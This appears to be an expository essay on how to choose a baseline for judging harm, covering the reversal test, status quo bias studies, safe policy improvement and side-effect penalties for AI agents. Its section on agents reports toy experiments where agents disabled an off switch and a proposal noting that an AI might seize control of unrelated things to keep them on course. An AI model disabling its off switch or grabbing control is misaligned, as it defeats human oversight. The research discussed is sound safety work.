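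Compared with 1832, the payment to slave owners brought abolition closer to a Pareto improvement. The enslaved gained their freedom, and the owners recovered much of what they would otherwise have lost. Taxpayers lost money, although many had petitioned for abolition and may have thought it worth the price. But if the baseline is what each person had a right to, compensation was due to the enslaved instead. They were owed years of wages and damages for what they had suffered, and the owners lost nothing that was rightly theirs.

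The best defence of the payment is that without it the law might have come later or not at all, because slave owners and their allies had seats in Parliament. Buchanan's view that reform has to start from where people are works well here as advice on how to get a law passed, but it doesn't show that the owners deserved the money. Wicksell's exception for illegitimate property would have allowed Parliament to refuse to pay them. The reform also wasn't made by consent, since nobody asked the enslaved whether they accepted the terms.

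### Three baselines for harm

The dispute over abolition depends on what it means to leave a person worse off. An evaluator can compare the person's position with how they were before, with how they would otherwise have been, or with what they are entitled to. Suppose Martin earns £80,000 a year, half of it from council contracts that an official steers to his firm because the two are old friends. The council introduces fair bidding, and Martin's income falls to £50,000 because the contracts he still wins are worth only £10,000 a year to him. If the council had done nothing, the official would have retired, her successor would have steered all the contracts to friends of his own, and Martin would have earned £40,000.

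| Baseline | Martin's income under the baseline | Effect of the reform on Martin |
|---|---|---|
| How he was before | £80,000 | £30,000 worse off |
| How he would otherwise have been | £40,000 | £10,000 better off |
| What he is entitled to (fair bidding) | £50,000 | No change |

Suppose Nadia's firm has never won a council contract but would earn £20,000 a year from them under fair bidding. If the council keeps the old system, she is no worse off than before, so a comparison with the past shows no harm, even though she gets £20,000 a year less than she is entitled to. Safety rules that compare a new system only with the old one have the same flaw. If the old system has always failed some people, a new one that fails them equally often will pass.

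In *Harm to Others* (1984), the philosopher Joel Feinberg distinguished between setting back a person's interests and wronging them, and argued that the criminal law should count as harm only setbacks that are also wrongs. On his account, the reform sets back Martin's interests but does not harm him in the sense that matters to the law, so he has no veto. But an evaluator then has to settle what people are entitled to before counting harms, and people who disagree about fairness will disagree about the count.

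Ben Bradley argues in *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) that none of the usual definitions of harm works. One definition says that an act harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. In one of his examples, Batman buys golf clubs for Robin and then decides to keep them. The definition implies that Batman has harmed Robin, when he has only failed to give him a present. The same definition can miss obvious harms. If one gunman kills a man whom a second gunman was about to kill anyway, the victim may be no worse off than he would have been without the first. Defining harm by what people are owed avoids some of these results, but Bradley rejects it because harm is supposed to help explain why an act is wrong, so its definition should not already assume which acts are wrong. He proposes that moral philosophers drop the concept and use clearer ones.

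An evaluator could follow this advice by reporting each comparison separately instead of giving one verdict on harm. The evaluator would report that Martin lost £30,000 compared with last year, but lost nothing he was entitled to. The council would still have to decide which fact matters, but nobody could present that decision as something the evaluator had measured.

### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord proposed the reversal test to check whether people prefer the present for good reasons or merely because it is the present. Their main example is a safe and affordable treatment that would raise human intelligence. A critic who thinks its overall consequences would be bad is asked to consider a safe way of lowering intelligence. Most critics would reject that too, which commits them to the view that intelligence is now at a local optimum, where a small move either way makes things worse.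 A quantity that can vary widely has few such points, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the present level were one of them. The critic therefore has to explain why it is. If no good explanation is available, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

Bostrom and Ord consider four explanations. First, evolution may have set the quantity at a good level. This is plausible for the size of the heart relative to the body, but less so for intelligence, because food is now plentiful and the demands of modern life are different. Second, the burden of changing may outweigh the benefits, as may be true of moving the United States to metric units, though that burden comes only once and the benefits last. Third, the change may be too risky, but greater intelligence could also help people deal with other risks, such as pandemics. Fourth, some views of ethics count only benefits to people who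 already exist or will exist whatever we do. Bostrom and Ord answer that existing people could benefit from becoming more intelligent, and that almost everyone agrees it would be bad for them to become less intelligent.

Some people who oppose a change pass the test easily. Michael Sandel, who objects to parents choosing their children's genes, seems to think parents already have too much influence over their children. He would welcome a reduction, so he does not claim the present level is ideal.

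The double reversal test is a response to critics who appeal to transition costs or risk. In the thought experiment, a poison that will cause mild brain damage enters the water supply and cannot be removed. A gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence by just enough to cancel the damage, and using it seems clearly right. Years later the poison begins to disappear, and people will become more intelligent than they were before the accident unless they act. It would be absurd to put more poison in the water to prevent this. Anyone who agrees has accepted the same higher intelligence that the critic rejected at the start. Since that is a judgement made all things considered, it should already account for the costs and risks of change.

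The simple test can expose a weak defence of the hospital's current settings. Suppose a manager refuses to either raise or lower the triage system's threshold for marking patients as urgent. If engineers chose the current threshold after comparing results at several levels, the manager has a good reason to refuse. If the supplier set it years ago and nobody has checked it since, the manager has no reason to think it is the best one.

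Bostrom and Ord say the reversal test applies to changes in a continuous quantity and gives a less definite result for large changes. They also describe a case in which the present is an optimum. If someone has exactly the average level of welfare, either raising or lowering it increases inequality, so anyone concerned only with equality has good reason to oppose both. Clarke (2016) argues that the test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook one way of meeting its burden of proof.

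### Nebel's reply

Nebel argues that preferring the status quo need not be irrational. One common theory holds that reasons come from people's desires, which can be irrational only if they are misinformed or arbitrary. Nebel argues that this theory gives no grounds for calling the preference irrational. Many people keep it when fully informed, and critics who call it arbitrary need to show that being the status quo is no reason to prefer something, but they only assume this.

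Nebel then uses Cohen's principle to answer the reversal test. Raising and lowering human intelligence might both destroy something valuable that exists now, such as present ways of life, so a person can have some reason to oppose both changes without believing that the current level is ideal. Nebel considers this only a partial defence, because the benefits of greater intelligence could still be larger. The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that the principle simply turns status quo bias into a theory. That objection would be stronger if experiments had shown that preferring the status quo is always a mistake, which Nebel disputes.

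Nebel's defence also doesn't support many existing arrangements. In one of his examples, a genie offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road without accidents, confusion or cost. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because Britain uses it now. An unexamined triage threshold is closer to this case than to a way of life. Defenders of the present can use Cohen's principle only if they can name something valuable that a change would destroy.

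### Experiments on status quo bias

William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser ran the experiments that gave status quo bias its name, reported in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making* (1988). They gave questionnaires to 486 unpaid students at Boston University and Harvard, mostly first-year business students. Each question described a decision, such as how to invest an inheritance from a great-uncle. In the neutral version all the options were new, while in the other versions one was already in place, for example because the great-uncle had left his money in a particular company's shares. The researchers varied which option was in place, so the status quo could not have been the best choice every time.

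In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's experiments, students chose 46 of the 66 options most often when the option was the status quo, less often in a neutral version with no status quo, and least often when something else was the status quo. One question asked how to divide a road-safety budget between cars and highways. When a 70–30 split in favour of cars was already in place, 52% chose it, compared with 18% in the neutral version and 16% when another split was in place. Pooling the answers, Samuelson and Zeckhauser estimated that an option's share as the status quo was about 17 percentage points plus 0.83 times its share in the neutral version. An option that half the students would choose in the neutral version would therefore get about 59% as the status quo, and unpopular options would gain the most.

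In another question, students had to divide water between a town and nearby farms during a drought. The versions differed only in how much the previous commissioner had given the town.

| Previous allocation to the town (acre-feet) | Average allocation chosen by students (acre-feet) |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 153,000 |
| 200,000 | 183,000 |
| 300,000 | 200,000 |

The students moved away from the old figure, but it still influenced them. In another set of questions, students leased aircraft for an airline in two successive years. The first year's choice had a significant effect in two versions of these questions but not in two others.

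Samuelson and Zeckhauser found similar patterns in real decisions. Only about 3% of Harvard employees changed their health plan in a typical year. Among employees aged 42 to 51, 43.1% of those who had enrolled before 1980 had the traditional Blue Cross plan, compared with 22.7% of new enrollees. This is weaker evidence of error than the questionnaire results, because long-standing members may have wanted to keep their doctors. When Blue Cross introduced a cheaper plan that still let members choose their doctor, 466 members switched to it in one year. Cohen might have said these employees were preserving something of value.

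Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of Americans recruited online (311 and 316 people). They found good support for the bias in the questions about the road-safety budget, investments and college jobs, but little in the one about the colour of a new car. They also calculated that the original study had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size it reported. Changing a car's colour before delivery costs almost nothing and carries little uncertainty, whereas moving to another college would disrupt a person's life. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people may take such drawbacks into account even when the question does not mention them. Some of the preference for the status quo may therefore be sensible caution. That explanation fits the investment question less well, because participants read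 that the costs of changing were insignificant.

These findings matter to anyone who relies on consent or votes to decide whether a new system is an improvement. Some people will reject a system they would have kept if it had been there first. The bias doesn't show whether the current system is safe, so an evaluator has to measure that system's results, which is often harder than asking people whether they want to keep it.

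### A veto for everyone on Earth

Contributors to an online debate about AI alignment, the effort to give AI systems acceptable aims, have taken the Pareto rule to its extreme. They were discussing a proposal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that would work out what each person would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. Delegates for everyone would then negotiate over what the AI should do. To protect individuals, the delegates could consider only actions that left nobody worse off than if no superintelligence existed.

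One contributor argued that no action would ever qualify as a Pareto improvement. Suppose Bob believes that anything as powerful as this AI has a duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no superintelligence than let one that neglects this duty decide the fate of the world. Dave is a heretic who does not want to be punished. If the AI punishes Dave, he is worse off than without it. If it doesn't, the outcome is worse by Bob's standards. Two such people among billions are enough to prevent any powerful AI from qualifying.

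Offering Bob something in return would not win him over, because he thinks an AI that neglects its duty is unacceptable whatever else it does. Compensation works only for people who will trade. Suppose ten people have a machine that can make 20 cakes. Nine are heretics, and the tenth is a fanatic who will trade but loses as much satisfaction from each cake a heretic receives as he gains from one of his own. Giving him 11 cakes and each heretic one leaves him better off by two cakes' worth of satisfaction, and the heretics gain too.

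Learning more might change Bob's mind if his view rests on a factual mistake. But if punishing heretics is one of his basic values, more knowledge may not change it, and the argument holds as long as even one person like him remains unmoved.

The AI could instead compare each action with what would happen if it existed but did nothing, a baseline that some designers of AI agents also use. Bob could then no longer object merely to the AI's existence, because it exists in both cases. But someone else might hold that an AI that never acts has no duties, and becomes unethical only when it acts without punishing heretics. That person would still object to every action that left Dave unpunished.

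The most promising response is to stop counting some objections, such as those based on preferences about how other people's lives go. Economists similarly do not reject a tax reform because a few people want their neighbours to suffer. Sen showed in 1970 that such preferences can make the Pareto principle conflict with even a small sphere of personal freedom. Ignoring them would resolve the deadlock caused by Bob's wish to see Dave punished, but two people without malice could still deadlock over which temple the AI should rebuild from the same ancient stones.

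A rule that also ignored the temple dispute could let the AI act, but it would no longer protect everyone from becoming worse off by their own standards. Its designers would have to decide which losses entitle a person to block a change. They would count Dave's claim not to be punished, since he has a right to be left alone, but not Bob's claim to have Dave punished, since Bob has no right to that.

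## Statistical guarantees of doing no worse than a baseline

A veto for every person would block almost any change. Machine learning researchers usually set a weaker requirement, that a new system should do at least as well as the old one on average and that its developers should be able to show this from data. In this field, a policy is a rule that assigns an action to each case, such as a treatment to each patient. Its value is the average outcome it would produce, and the reference policy is the rule already in use. Safe policy improvement means learning a new policy from past records and adopting it only if, with probability at least 1 − δ, its value is no lower than the reference policy's. Here δ is the chance of a mistake that the developers accept, often 5%. Lee and colleagues instead use δ for the tolerance margin.

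### Testing a new policy on old records

*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) sets out the procedure, and *Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2026) builds on it. The analyst first splits the records in two, using one part to find a promising new policy and the other only to test it. The test needs separate records because a policy chosen for its results on certain records will look better on those records than it really is.

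The analyst then has to estimate how the new policy would have done, usually by reweighting past cases. Suppose doctors gave a certain kind of patient drug A 80% of the time and drug B 20%, and the new policy would always give B. Each past patient of this kind who received B then counts five times, and those who received A don't count. This works only if the doctors sometimes gave B, and if the records include everything that influenced both their choice and the outcome.

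Finally, the analyst subtracts a multiple of the standard error from the estimated improvement to get a lower confidence bound. For a δ of 5% and a single candidate, the multiple is about 1.645. If the bound is above zero, the organisation adopts the new policy, and otherwise it keeps the old one. Suppose the new policy appears to raise the success rate by three percentage points, with a standard error of two points. The bound is 3 − 1.645 × 2, or about −0.3 points, so the organisation keeps the old policy. With four times as many records, the standard error would fall to one point and the bound would rise to about 1.4 points, so the same estimate would justify the change.

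The old policy can therefore stay in place because there is too little evidence, even if it is no better than the new one. A tolerance margin makes it easier to switch. An organisation willing to risk a loss of one point could adopt the new policy once the bound exceeds −1, which it already does with the smaller set of records.

The probability 1 − δ describes how reliable the procedure is, not how likely it is that a particular policy that passes is at least as good as the baseline. If a company set δ at 0.05 and tested 100 policies that were all very slightly worse than its present one, about five could pass, and all of those that passed would be worse than the present policy.

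### Leaving unclear cases to the old policy

Sawarni and colleagues let the new policy abstain in some cases and leave the decision to the reference policy. Their algorithm finds the policy with the highest estimated value, along with others that score nearly as well. For each of these others, it builds a version that abstains wherever that policy and the top one would choose different actions. It then picks the version that performs best on fresh records. To encourage abstention, the algorithm scores each one as the average outcome of the two possible actions plus a small bonus, p.

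In theory, the bonus speeds up learning, so that the gap between the learned policy and the best available one shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n instead of the usual 1/√n, where n is the number of records. But the bonus exists only in the calculation, so a patient gains nothing from it when the algorithm abstains, and the old policy that takes over may do worse than the average of the two actions. The protection therefore has to come from the test against the reference policy.

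The safe version of the method tries several bonuses, from smallest to largest, and returns the first policy whose lower bound is above zero. Testing several candidates raises the chance that one passes by luck, so each test uses a stricter error limit. With five bonuses and a δ of 5%, each test allows a 1% chance of error, and the multiple rises from 1.645 to about 2.33.

Sawarni and colleagues tested the method on synthetic people with five features, each drawn uniformly between zero and one. The effect of treatment was 2(X₁ + X₂ − 1), where X₁ and X₂ are the first two features, so treatment helped half the people and hurt the other half. They varied the size of the dataset from 200 to 5,000 people, the noise in the outcomes, and the gap between the reference policy and the best possible one. They report 100 repetitions per setting in the main text and 500 in the appendix.

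With δ at 5%, the method returned a policy worse than the reference in at most 5% of runs. With 1,000 people or more, it found improvements more often than the alternatives, including two versions of Thomas and colleagues' test, but with 500 or fewer it did worse than simply testing the policy with the highest estimated value.

The simulation was favourable in that two recorded features fully determined each person's treatment effect, so a good enough policy could avoid harming anyone. Real records rarely contain everything that determines who benefits.

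### Choosing the best of several answers

The same test can help a company decide how to use a language model. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N answers to a question and a separate scoring program picks the one it rates highest. A larger N raises the score of the chosen answer but not always its quality, because a larger set of answers also includes more that the program overrates. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) show that as N grew on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the average score kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell.

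The reference policy here is N = 1, which means using the model's first answer. Schweisthal and colleagues compute a lower confidence bound on the improvement over it for each candidate N and choose the N with the highest bound. If no bound is above zero, they keep N = 1. They make the bounds valid for all candidates at once to account for choosing among them.

Ordinary reweighting requires the probability that the model would write each answer, which companies that rent a model often cannot see. Schweisthal and colleagues use the answer's rank instead. If an answer scores higher than a share F of the model's answers, best-of-N chooses it about N × F^(N−1) times as often as the model writes it. With N = 4, an answer at the 90th percentile gets a weight of about 2.9 and a median answer gets a weight of 0.5. With N = 100, the very best answers get weights of almost 100, so the estimate depends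 on few records and is very uncertain. This uncertainty reduces the lower bound, which makes a large N less likely to be chosen unless the evidence for it is strong.

Schweisthal and colleagues prove that, as the number of records grows, this method guarantees no harm with high probability, where harm means a lower average reward. A setting can meet this guarantee if the model answers more questions correctly overall, even if it gets some wrong that it used to get right. These new errors are known as negative flips.

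### Learning on a safety budget

A system that learns while it serves people has to try options whose results it does not yet know. In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses among options and sees only the result of its own choice. Conservative bandits, which date from work by Wu and colleagues in 2016, limit the losses from trying unfamiliar options. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee (2026) explain in *Conservative Dueling Bandits* that at every round, a conservative learner's total reward so far must be at least a fraction 1 − α of what the reference policy would have earned by then.

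The learner tracks how much reward it can lose without breaking the guarantee. Suppose the reference policy earns 0.5 per round and α is 10%, so the learner must average at least 0.45. Each round with the reference policy adds 0.05 to the permissible loss, while trying an option that might earn nothing could use up 0.45. The learner therefore has to use the reference policy nine times before each such trial. As evidence builds up that the option is good, the lowest reward the learner must allow for rises, and it needs fewer rounds with the reference policy before each trial.

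If each round involves a different patient, nine patients receive the usual treatment and the tenth bears the risk of the trial. The total can stay within the limit even if the trial goes very badly for that patient, much as the compensation test lets some people's gains offset others' losses. The learner may also perform 10% worse than the reference policy indefinitely, so α is a tolerance margin.

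Deb and colleagues extend the idea to systems that learn from comparisons, such as a chatbot whose user sees two answers and picks the better one. Their constraint counts only the better answer of each pair, so any pair that includes the reference answer satisfies it, however bad the other answer is. They chose this rule because an ordinary conservative learner returns to the reference answer when its budget runs out, and comparing that answer with itself provides no information. Pairing it with an informative alternative lets the system keep learning.

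In simulations, both constrained algorithms met the constraint at every round, while versions without the constraint violated it early in nearly all settings. The constrained algorithms lost some reward, but far less than a learner that always used the reference option.

### How a better average can hide harm

Suppose an old treatment works for 50% of patients and a new one for 60%, and a trial has measured both rates perfectly. The new treatment is better on average, but the share of patients it harms, meaning those for whom the old treatment would have worked and the new one fails, can be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The table shows the two extremes for 100 patients.

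| Result for the patient | Least possible harm | Most possible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds with either treatment | 50 | 10 |
| Succeeds only with the new treatment | 10 | 50 |
| Succeeds only with the old treatment | 0 | 40 |
| Fails with either treatment | 40 | 0 |

Both columns give 50 successes with the old treatment and 60 with the new one. The trial cannot distinguish them, however many patients it recruits, because each patient receives only one treatment and nobody observes what the other would have done.

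Anyone harmed by the new treatment fails with it but would have succeeded with the old one, so the harm rate cannot exceed the new treatment's failure rate or the old treatment's success rate. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) cites a 2022 result by Kallus that gives the upper limit as min(1 − μ₁, μ₀), where μ₀ and μ₁ are the success rates with the old and new treatments. Here the new treatment's failure rate is 40% and the old treatment's success rate is 50%, so the limit is 40%.

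Recorded patient features can narrow the range for the share of patients harmed. Suppose a blood test divides the patients into two equal groups. The new treatment raises the success rate from 10% to 20% in the first group and from 90% to 100% in the second, so the overall rates are still 50% and 60%. It can harm at most 10% of the first group, because only 10% succeeded before, and nobody in the second, because everyone there now succeeds. The upper limit on the share of all patients harmed falls from 40% to 5%.

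### Limiting the harm rate

One way to protect individuals is to limit how often bad results occur. Avery, da Silva and Jensen (2026) do this in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies* for a system that proposes treatments one after another. They set a limit, for example 1%, on the share of steps at which the outcome falls more than a margin ω below what standard care would have produced. Nobody observes the outcome under standard care, so they estimate an upper bound for it from past records and compare the new treatment with that bound.

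Jin and Egami limit the harm rate itself, for outcomes that are either success or failure. Their method, conformal policy learning, starts with data from an experiment. It marks the treated people who failed and the untreated people who succeeded, because the treatment might harm any of them. Many would have had the same result with or without treatment, so the marks overstate the harm. The method then scores people by their estimated gain from treatment, divided by the highest possible harm rate for people with the same features.

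When a new person arrives, the method counts the marked people in a comparison set whose scores are at least as good as the new person's. It adds one to this count and divides by the size of the set plus one. The new person receives the treatment if the result is no more than α. For example, with 199 people in the set and an α of 5%, a count of seven gives 8/200, or 4%, so the person receives the treatment. A count of twelve gives 13/200, or 6.5%, so the person does not.

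This keeps the probability that a new person both receives the treatment and is harmed by it at or below α, even if the predictions behind the scores are poor. The proof assumes that the experiment assigned treatment at random with known probabilities, that new people come from the same population, and that one person's treatment does not affect another's outcome. If the data come from ordinary records instead of an experiment, the records must include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, and the guarantee becomes approximate.

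The limit applies to the share of all people who are harmed, including those who don't receive the new treatment. If a rule treats 20% of people and α is 5%, the treatment could harm a quarter of those who receive it. Harm here means doing worse than under the old treatment, so a rule that treats nobody has a harm rate of zero, however many people the new treatment would have helped. Those people are like Nadia, whose firm never got the contracts it would have won under fair bidding.

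*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wu and Shi, 2026) studies repeated decisions, such as monthly changes to a patient's drugs. Its method subtracts from each outcome a penalty of β times the estimated harm rate relative to a reference action. This is related to the penalties some designers impose on AI agents for departing from a default. In the paper's example, four patients each face two choices between surgery and medication. Surgery both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but is the worse option in half the cases. Surgery followed by medication gives 29 and halves the harm rate.

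To estimate the harm rate this way, Li and colleagues have to assume a value for ρ, the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions, and the data cannot confirm that value. If the outcomes follow normal distributions, the harm rate is Φ(−d/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the average gain and s is the standard deviation of individual gains. Here s² = σ₀² + σ₁² − 2ρσ₀σ₁, where σ₀ and σ₁ are the standard deviations of the outcomes under each action. Suppose the average gain is 1 and both standard deviations are 2. The harm rate is then 36% if ρ is 0, 31% if it is 0.5, and 13% if it is 0.9. They recommend trying a range of values for ρ.

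They applied the method to monthly records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. The table gives their estimates with ρ set to zero.

| Policy | Average outcome | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Past treatment decisions | 3.345 | 38.3% |
| Learned without a harm penalty | 6.063 | 26.8% |
| Learned with β = 3 | 5.324 | 12.2% |
| Learned with β = 7 | 5.095 | 6.5% |

The heavier penalty cut the estimated harm rate by about three-quarters and the average outcome by about a sixth. The size of the reduction in harm is uncertain because Li and colleagues report the same harm rates for the first two policies at every value of ρ they tried, even though their formula makes the harm rate depend on ρ.

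Their theorem bounds the difference in harm between the learned policy and the best policy for the chosen penalty. With a small β, that best policy may still harm many people, so the theorem does not put a fixed limit on harm either. The method also assumes that the records include every factor that affected both treatment and outcome.

### When the best rule is to keep the old decision

Records often omit such factors. People who join a training course may be more motivated than those who do not, and motivation could raise their earnings even without the course. Statisticians call this unobserved confounding, and collecting more records of the same kind does not remove it.

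Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, assume that hidden factors multiply or divide a person's odds of treatment by at most a number, Λ, compared with the odds for people with the same recorded features. With Λ = 2, someone whose records suggest a 50% chance of treatment may have had a true chance between 33% and 67%. If Λ is 1, hidden factors have no influence. For larger values, the data give only a range for the average effect of treatment on each kind of person, from τ⁻ to τ⁺.

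They then look for the policy with the largest guaranteed improvement over the reference policy, whatever the true effects within those ranges. If there are no other restrictions on the policy, the optimal decision for each kind of person is as follows:

- If no value in the range is negative, treat.
- If no value in the range is positive, do not treat.
- If the range includes both positive and negative values, keep the old decision.

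The third case follows from comparing the worst outcomes. Starting treatment could make people worse off because τ⁻ is negative, and stopping it could make them worse off because τ⁺ is positive. Keeping the old decision changes nothing, so its worst case is zero, which is better than a loss.

The sizes of the possible gain and loss do not matter in this case, but they do under minimax regret, a criterion that minimizes the largest possible shortfall from the better action. When the range includes both positive and negative values, the minimax-regret rule is to treat a randomly chosen share τ⁺/(τ⁺ − τ⁻) of people, regardless of the old decision.

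| Possible effect of treatment | Old decision | Baseline-relative rule | Minimax regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +9 | Do not treat | Do not treat | Treat 90% |
| −9 to +1 | Treat | Treat | Treat 10% |

In the first row, the baseline-relative rule gives up a possible gain of nine to avoid a possible loss of one. In the second, it continues a treatment that may be making people worse off by nine, because stopping might make them worse off by one.

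Jin and colleagues applied their methods to a study of 9,223 disadvantaged American adults under the Job Training Partnership Act. Applicants were randomly offered training, but about 23% did not follow their assignment, so hidden factors may have influenced who took part. The outcome was earnings over 30 months, minus $1,216 for the cost of training. With Λ = 1, the baseline-relative rule assigned training to nearly everyone, but with Λ at 1.5 or more, it assigned training to almost nobody, because the lowest possible effect was below zero for nearly all applicants.

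The baseline in that analysis was no training. If it had been training for everyone, a policy based on the theorem would have trained every applicant whose range included both positive and negative values. A minimax-regret policy that used the random offers to estimate the ranges would have trained about 96% of the applicants.

In a simulation where the true Λ was about 4.5, Jin and colleagues also compared the baseline-relative rule with one that chooses the action with the better worst-case outcome. The baseline-relative rule gave better average results when the assumed Λ was below the true value and worse results when it was above, so overestimating the hidden factors also has a downside.

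### Prudence and entrenchment

The usual argument for caution applies here too, since a mistake could be large and permanent. It is strongest when there is good evidence that the old decision works. Waiting makes even more sense if someone is collecting the evidence that would settle the question.

But the theorem doesn't require evidence that the old decision is good. It protects even a policy that nobody has tested, and poor measurement strengthens that protection. Suppose staff in the invented hospital record symptoms less fully for group B than for group A. Hidden factors could then affect group B's results more, so the range of possible effects is wider and more likely to include both benefit and harm. Group B is also a quarter the size of group A, which would make its standard errors about twice as large even if the records were equally good. The hospital could end up improving its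 software for group A while keeping a system that makes serious errors for 20% of group B.

The choice of Λ can make the problem worse. Jin and colleagues suggest basing it on how strongly the recorded features influence treatment, or on results from a random offer like the one in the training study, but they say the choice remains unresolved. A supplier that wants to keep its old system could argue for a large Λ, and the rule would then keep the old decision in almost every case.

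An evaluator can check for this by running the rule again with the new decision as the baseline. This is similar to Bostrom and Ord's reversal test, in which one considers a change in the opposite direction. If the rule keeps whichever decision it starts from, the data don't show that either is better, and the evaluator should report that the evidence is inconclusive, not that the old system is safer.

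Resolving the uncertainty usually means trying both options. A hospital could randomly assign the old or new software to patients for whom the range includes both positive and negative values, and use the results to decide. Jin and colleagues describe another option for treatments that people already choose for themselves, such as job training. People keep that choice unless the data justify requiring or forbidding the treatment. Triage patients don't have this option because the hospital chooses the software.

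## AI agents held close to a default course of action

A test on past records can protect only the outcomes that somebody recorded. An AI agent, a system that takes many steps towards a goal with little supervision, can also do damage that its designers never thought to measure. Some designers therefore choose a default, such as doing nothing or acting as a person probably would, and keep the agent close to it. This doesn't require a list of every possible harm, as long as the default is reasonably safe.

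### Penalties for side effects

Imagine a robot whose task is to cross a room quickly. A vase stands on the shortest path, and the robot's reward counts only speed, so it knocks the vase over. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, replace the reward at each step with

reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state),

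where β sets how much the distance matters. Suppose knocking over the vase saves one point's worth of time and counts as a distance of 0.1. With β at 50, the penalty is five points, so the robot goes round. A robot that makes omelettes has to break eggs, but if an omelette is worth 50 points and the penalty for the eggs is ten, it will still break them.

The baseline state can be the world as it was when the agent started, the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted, or the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest step. The choice between the past and what would otherwise have happened determines how the agent behaves, just as it determined whether the council's reform harmed Martin.

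Krakovna and colleagues compared the baselines in very small simulated worlds. In one, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and touching the sushi doesn't help the agent get there faster. In another, a belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off the belt. The table gives the results when distance means the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state, with a discount for states that take longer to reach.

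| Baseline | Sushi test | Vase test |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes the sushi away from the customer | Agent saves the vase |
| Agent never acted | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase, then puts it back on the belt |
| Agent skipped its latest step | Agent leaves the sushi alone | Agent saves the vase |

Under the starting-state baseline, eaten sushi counts as a change from the starting state, so the agent stops the customer from eating it. The never-acted baseline uses the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing, and in that world the vase is broken. An intact vase therefore adds a penalty at every later step, which the agent avoids by saving the vase, collecting its 50 points and then letting the vase break. The latest-step baseline penalizes the rescue only once, when the agent earns the reward, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it.

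The latest-step baseline also has gaps. Once damage has happened, it becomes part of the next baseline, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to repair it. Putting a vase on the belt does no immediate harm, so Krakovna and colleagues compare forecasts of what would follow if the agent did nothing afterwards. The agent is also not penalized for harm that inaction would have caused anyway. If a driver does nothing on a winding road, the car will crash and spill any coffee inside, so a driving agent would incur no penalty for spilling the coffee itself. Following the road would be a better default, but designers would have to choose a suitable default for each task.

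How distance from the baseline is measured also matters. If the measure records only whether the agent can still get back to the baseline, the penalty for breaking one vase is the same as for breaking a hundred. In another test, the agent could disable an off switch that would otherwise stop it before it reached its goal. With the never-acted baseline, agents disabled the switch when the penalty counted only lost options. Penalizing gains in options as well as losses prevented this, but it can also discourage useful changes.

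These results come from toy worlds with a perfect simulator. For each test, Krakovna and colleagues also chose the β that scored best on the designers' true goal, which real designers usually can't compute. The failures are more informative than the successes because they occurred even with the most favourable β.

### Larger worlds and newer agents

The sushi problem reappears when the default covers the whole world. *A list of core AI safety problems* proposes penalising a powerful AI system for any divergence from the course events would take if no powerful AI acted. It acknowledges that this alone would encourage the system to take control of unrelated things to keep them on their predicted course. Its remedy is to make the system so uncertain about human behaviour that it cannot even assign probabilities to what people will do. Leaving people alone then becomes the best way to limit the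 worst possible divergence. A commenter asked how to define divergence so that the system could still do its job, since almost any action changes the future in countless small ways, and there is no agreed answer.

The latest-step baseline has lasted better. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) adopts it and penalises only harmful changes. Developers of language-model agents that use software tools have mostly turned to narrower checks. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes guards that give each tool call only the permissions it needs, or block actions that are hard to reverse. These checks don't require simulating the whole world, but they can miss harm from a sequence of steps that each look harmless.

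Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, use the general penalty without the simulator. Several smaller models score each action the agent is considering, along with a default action. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of scores, multiplied by a weight that rises after a harmful action and falls after a harmless one. Designers specify the long-run rate of harm they will accept and no longer have to guess the weight.

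Overman and Bayati tried this on *Hero of Kendrickstone*, a text-based adventure game with labels for unethical choices, in ten runs of 100 steps.

| Agent | Violations | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the default action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 |

With the 15% target, the agent earned about as much as an unrestricted one and committed far fewer violations. The zero in the top row follows from how the default and the score were defined. The default was whichever available action had the fewest violations, and the score counted only violations beyond that minimum, so if every option in a scene hurt somebody, the one with the fewest violations still counted as harmless. The mathematical guarantee also assumes that the default does no harm. Overman and Bayati add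 that a method for controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

### Choosing from the best of what people do

For rare catastrophes, a default made up of ordinary behaviour can work better. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement *New paper* (2015) presents Jessica Taylor's design for an agent called a quantilizer. The agent starts from a trusted probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. It ranks the actions by how well they serve its goal and picks at random from the top fraction, q (the top 1% if q = 0.01). An agent that simply maximised its stock market winnings might crash the market to do so, but people rarely do that, so a quantilizer would rarely do it either.

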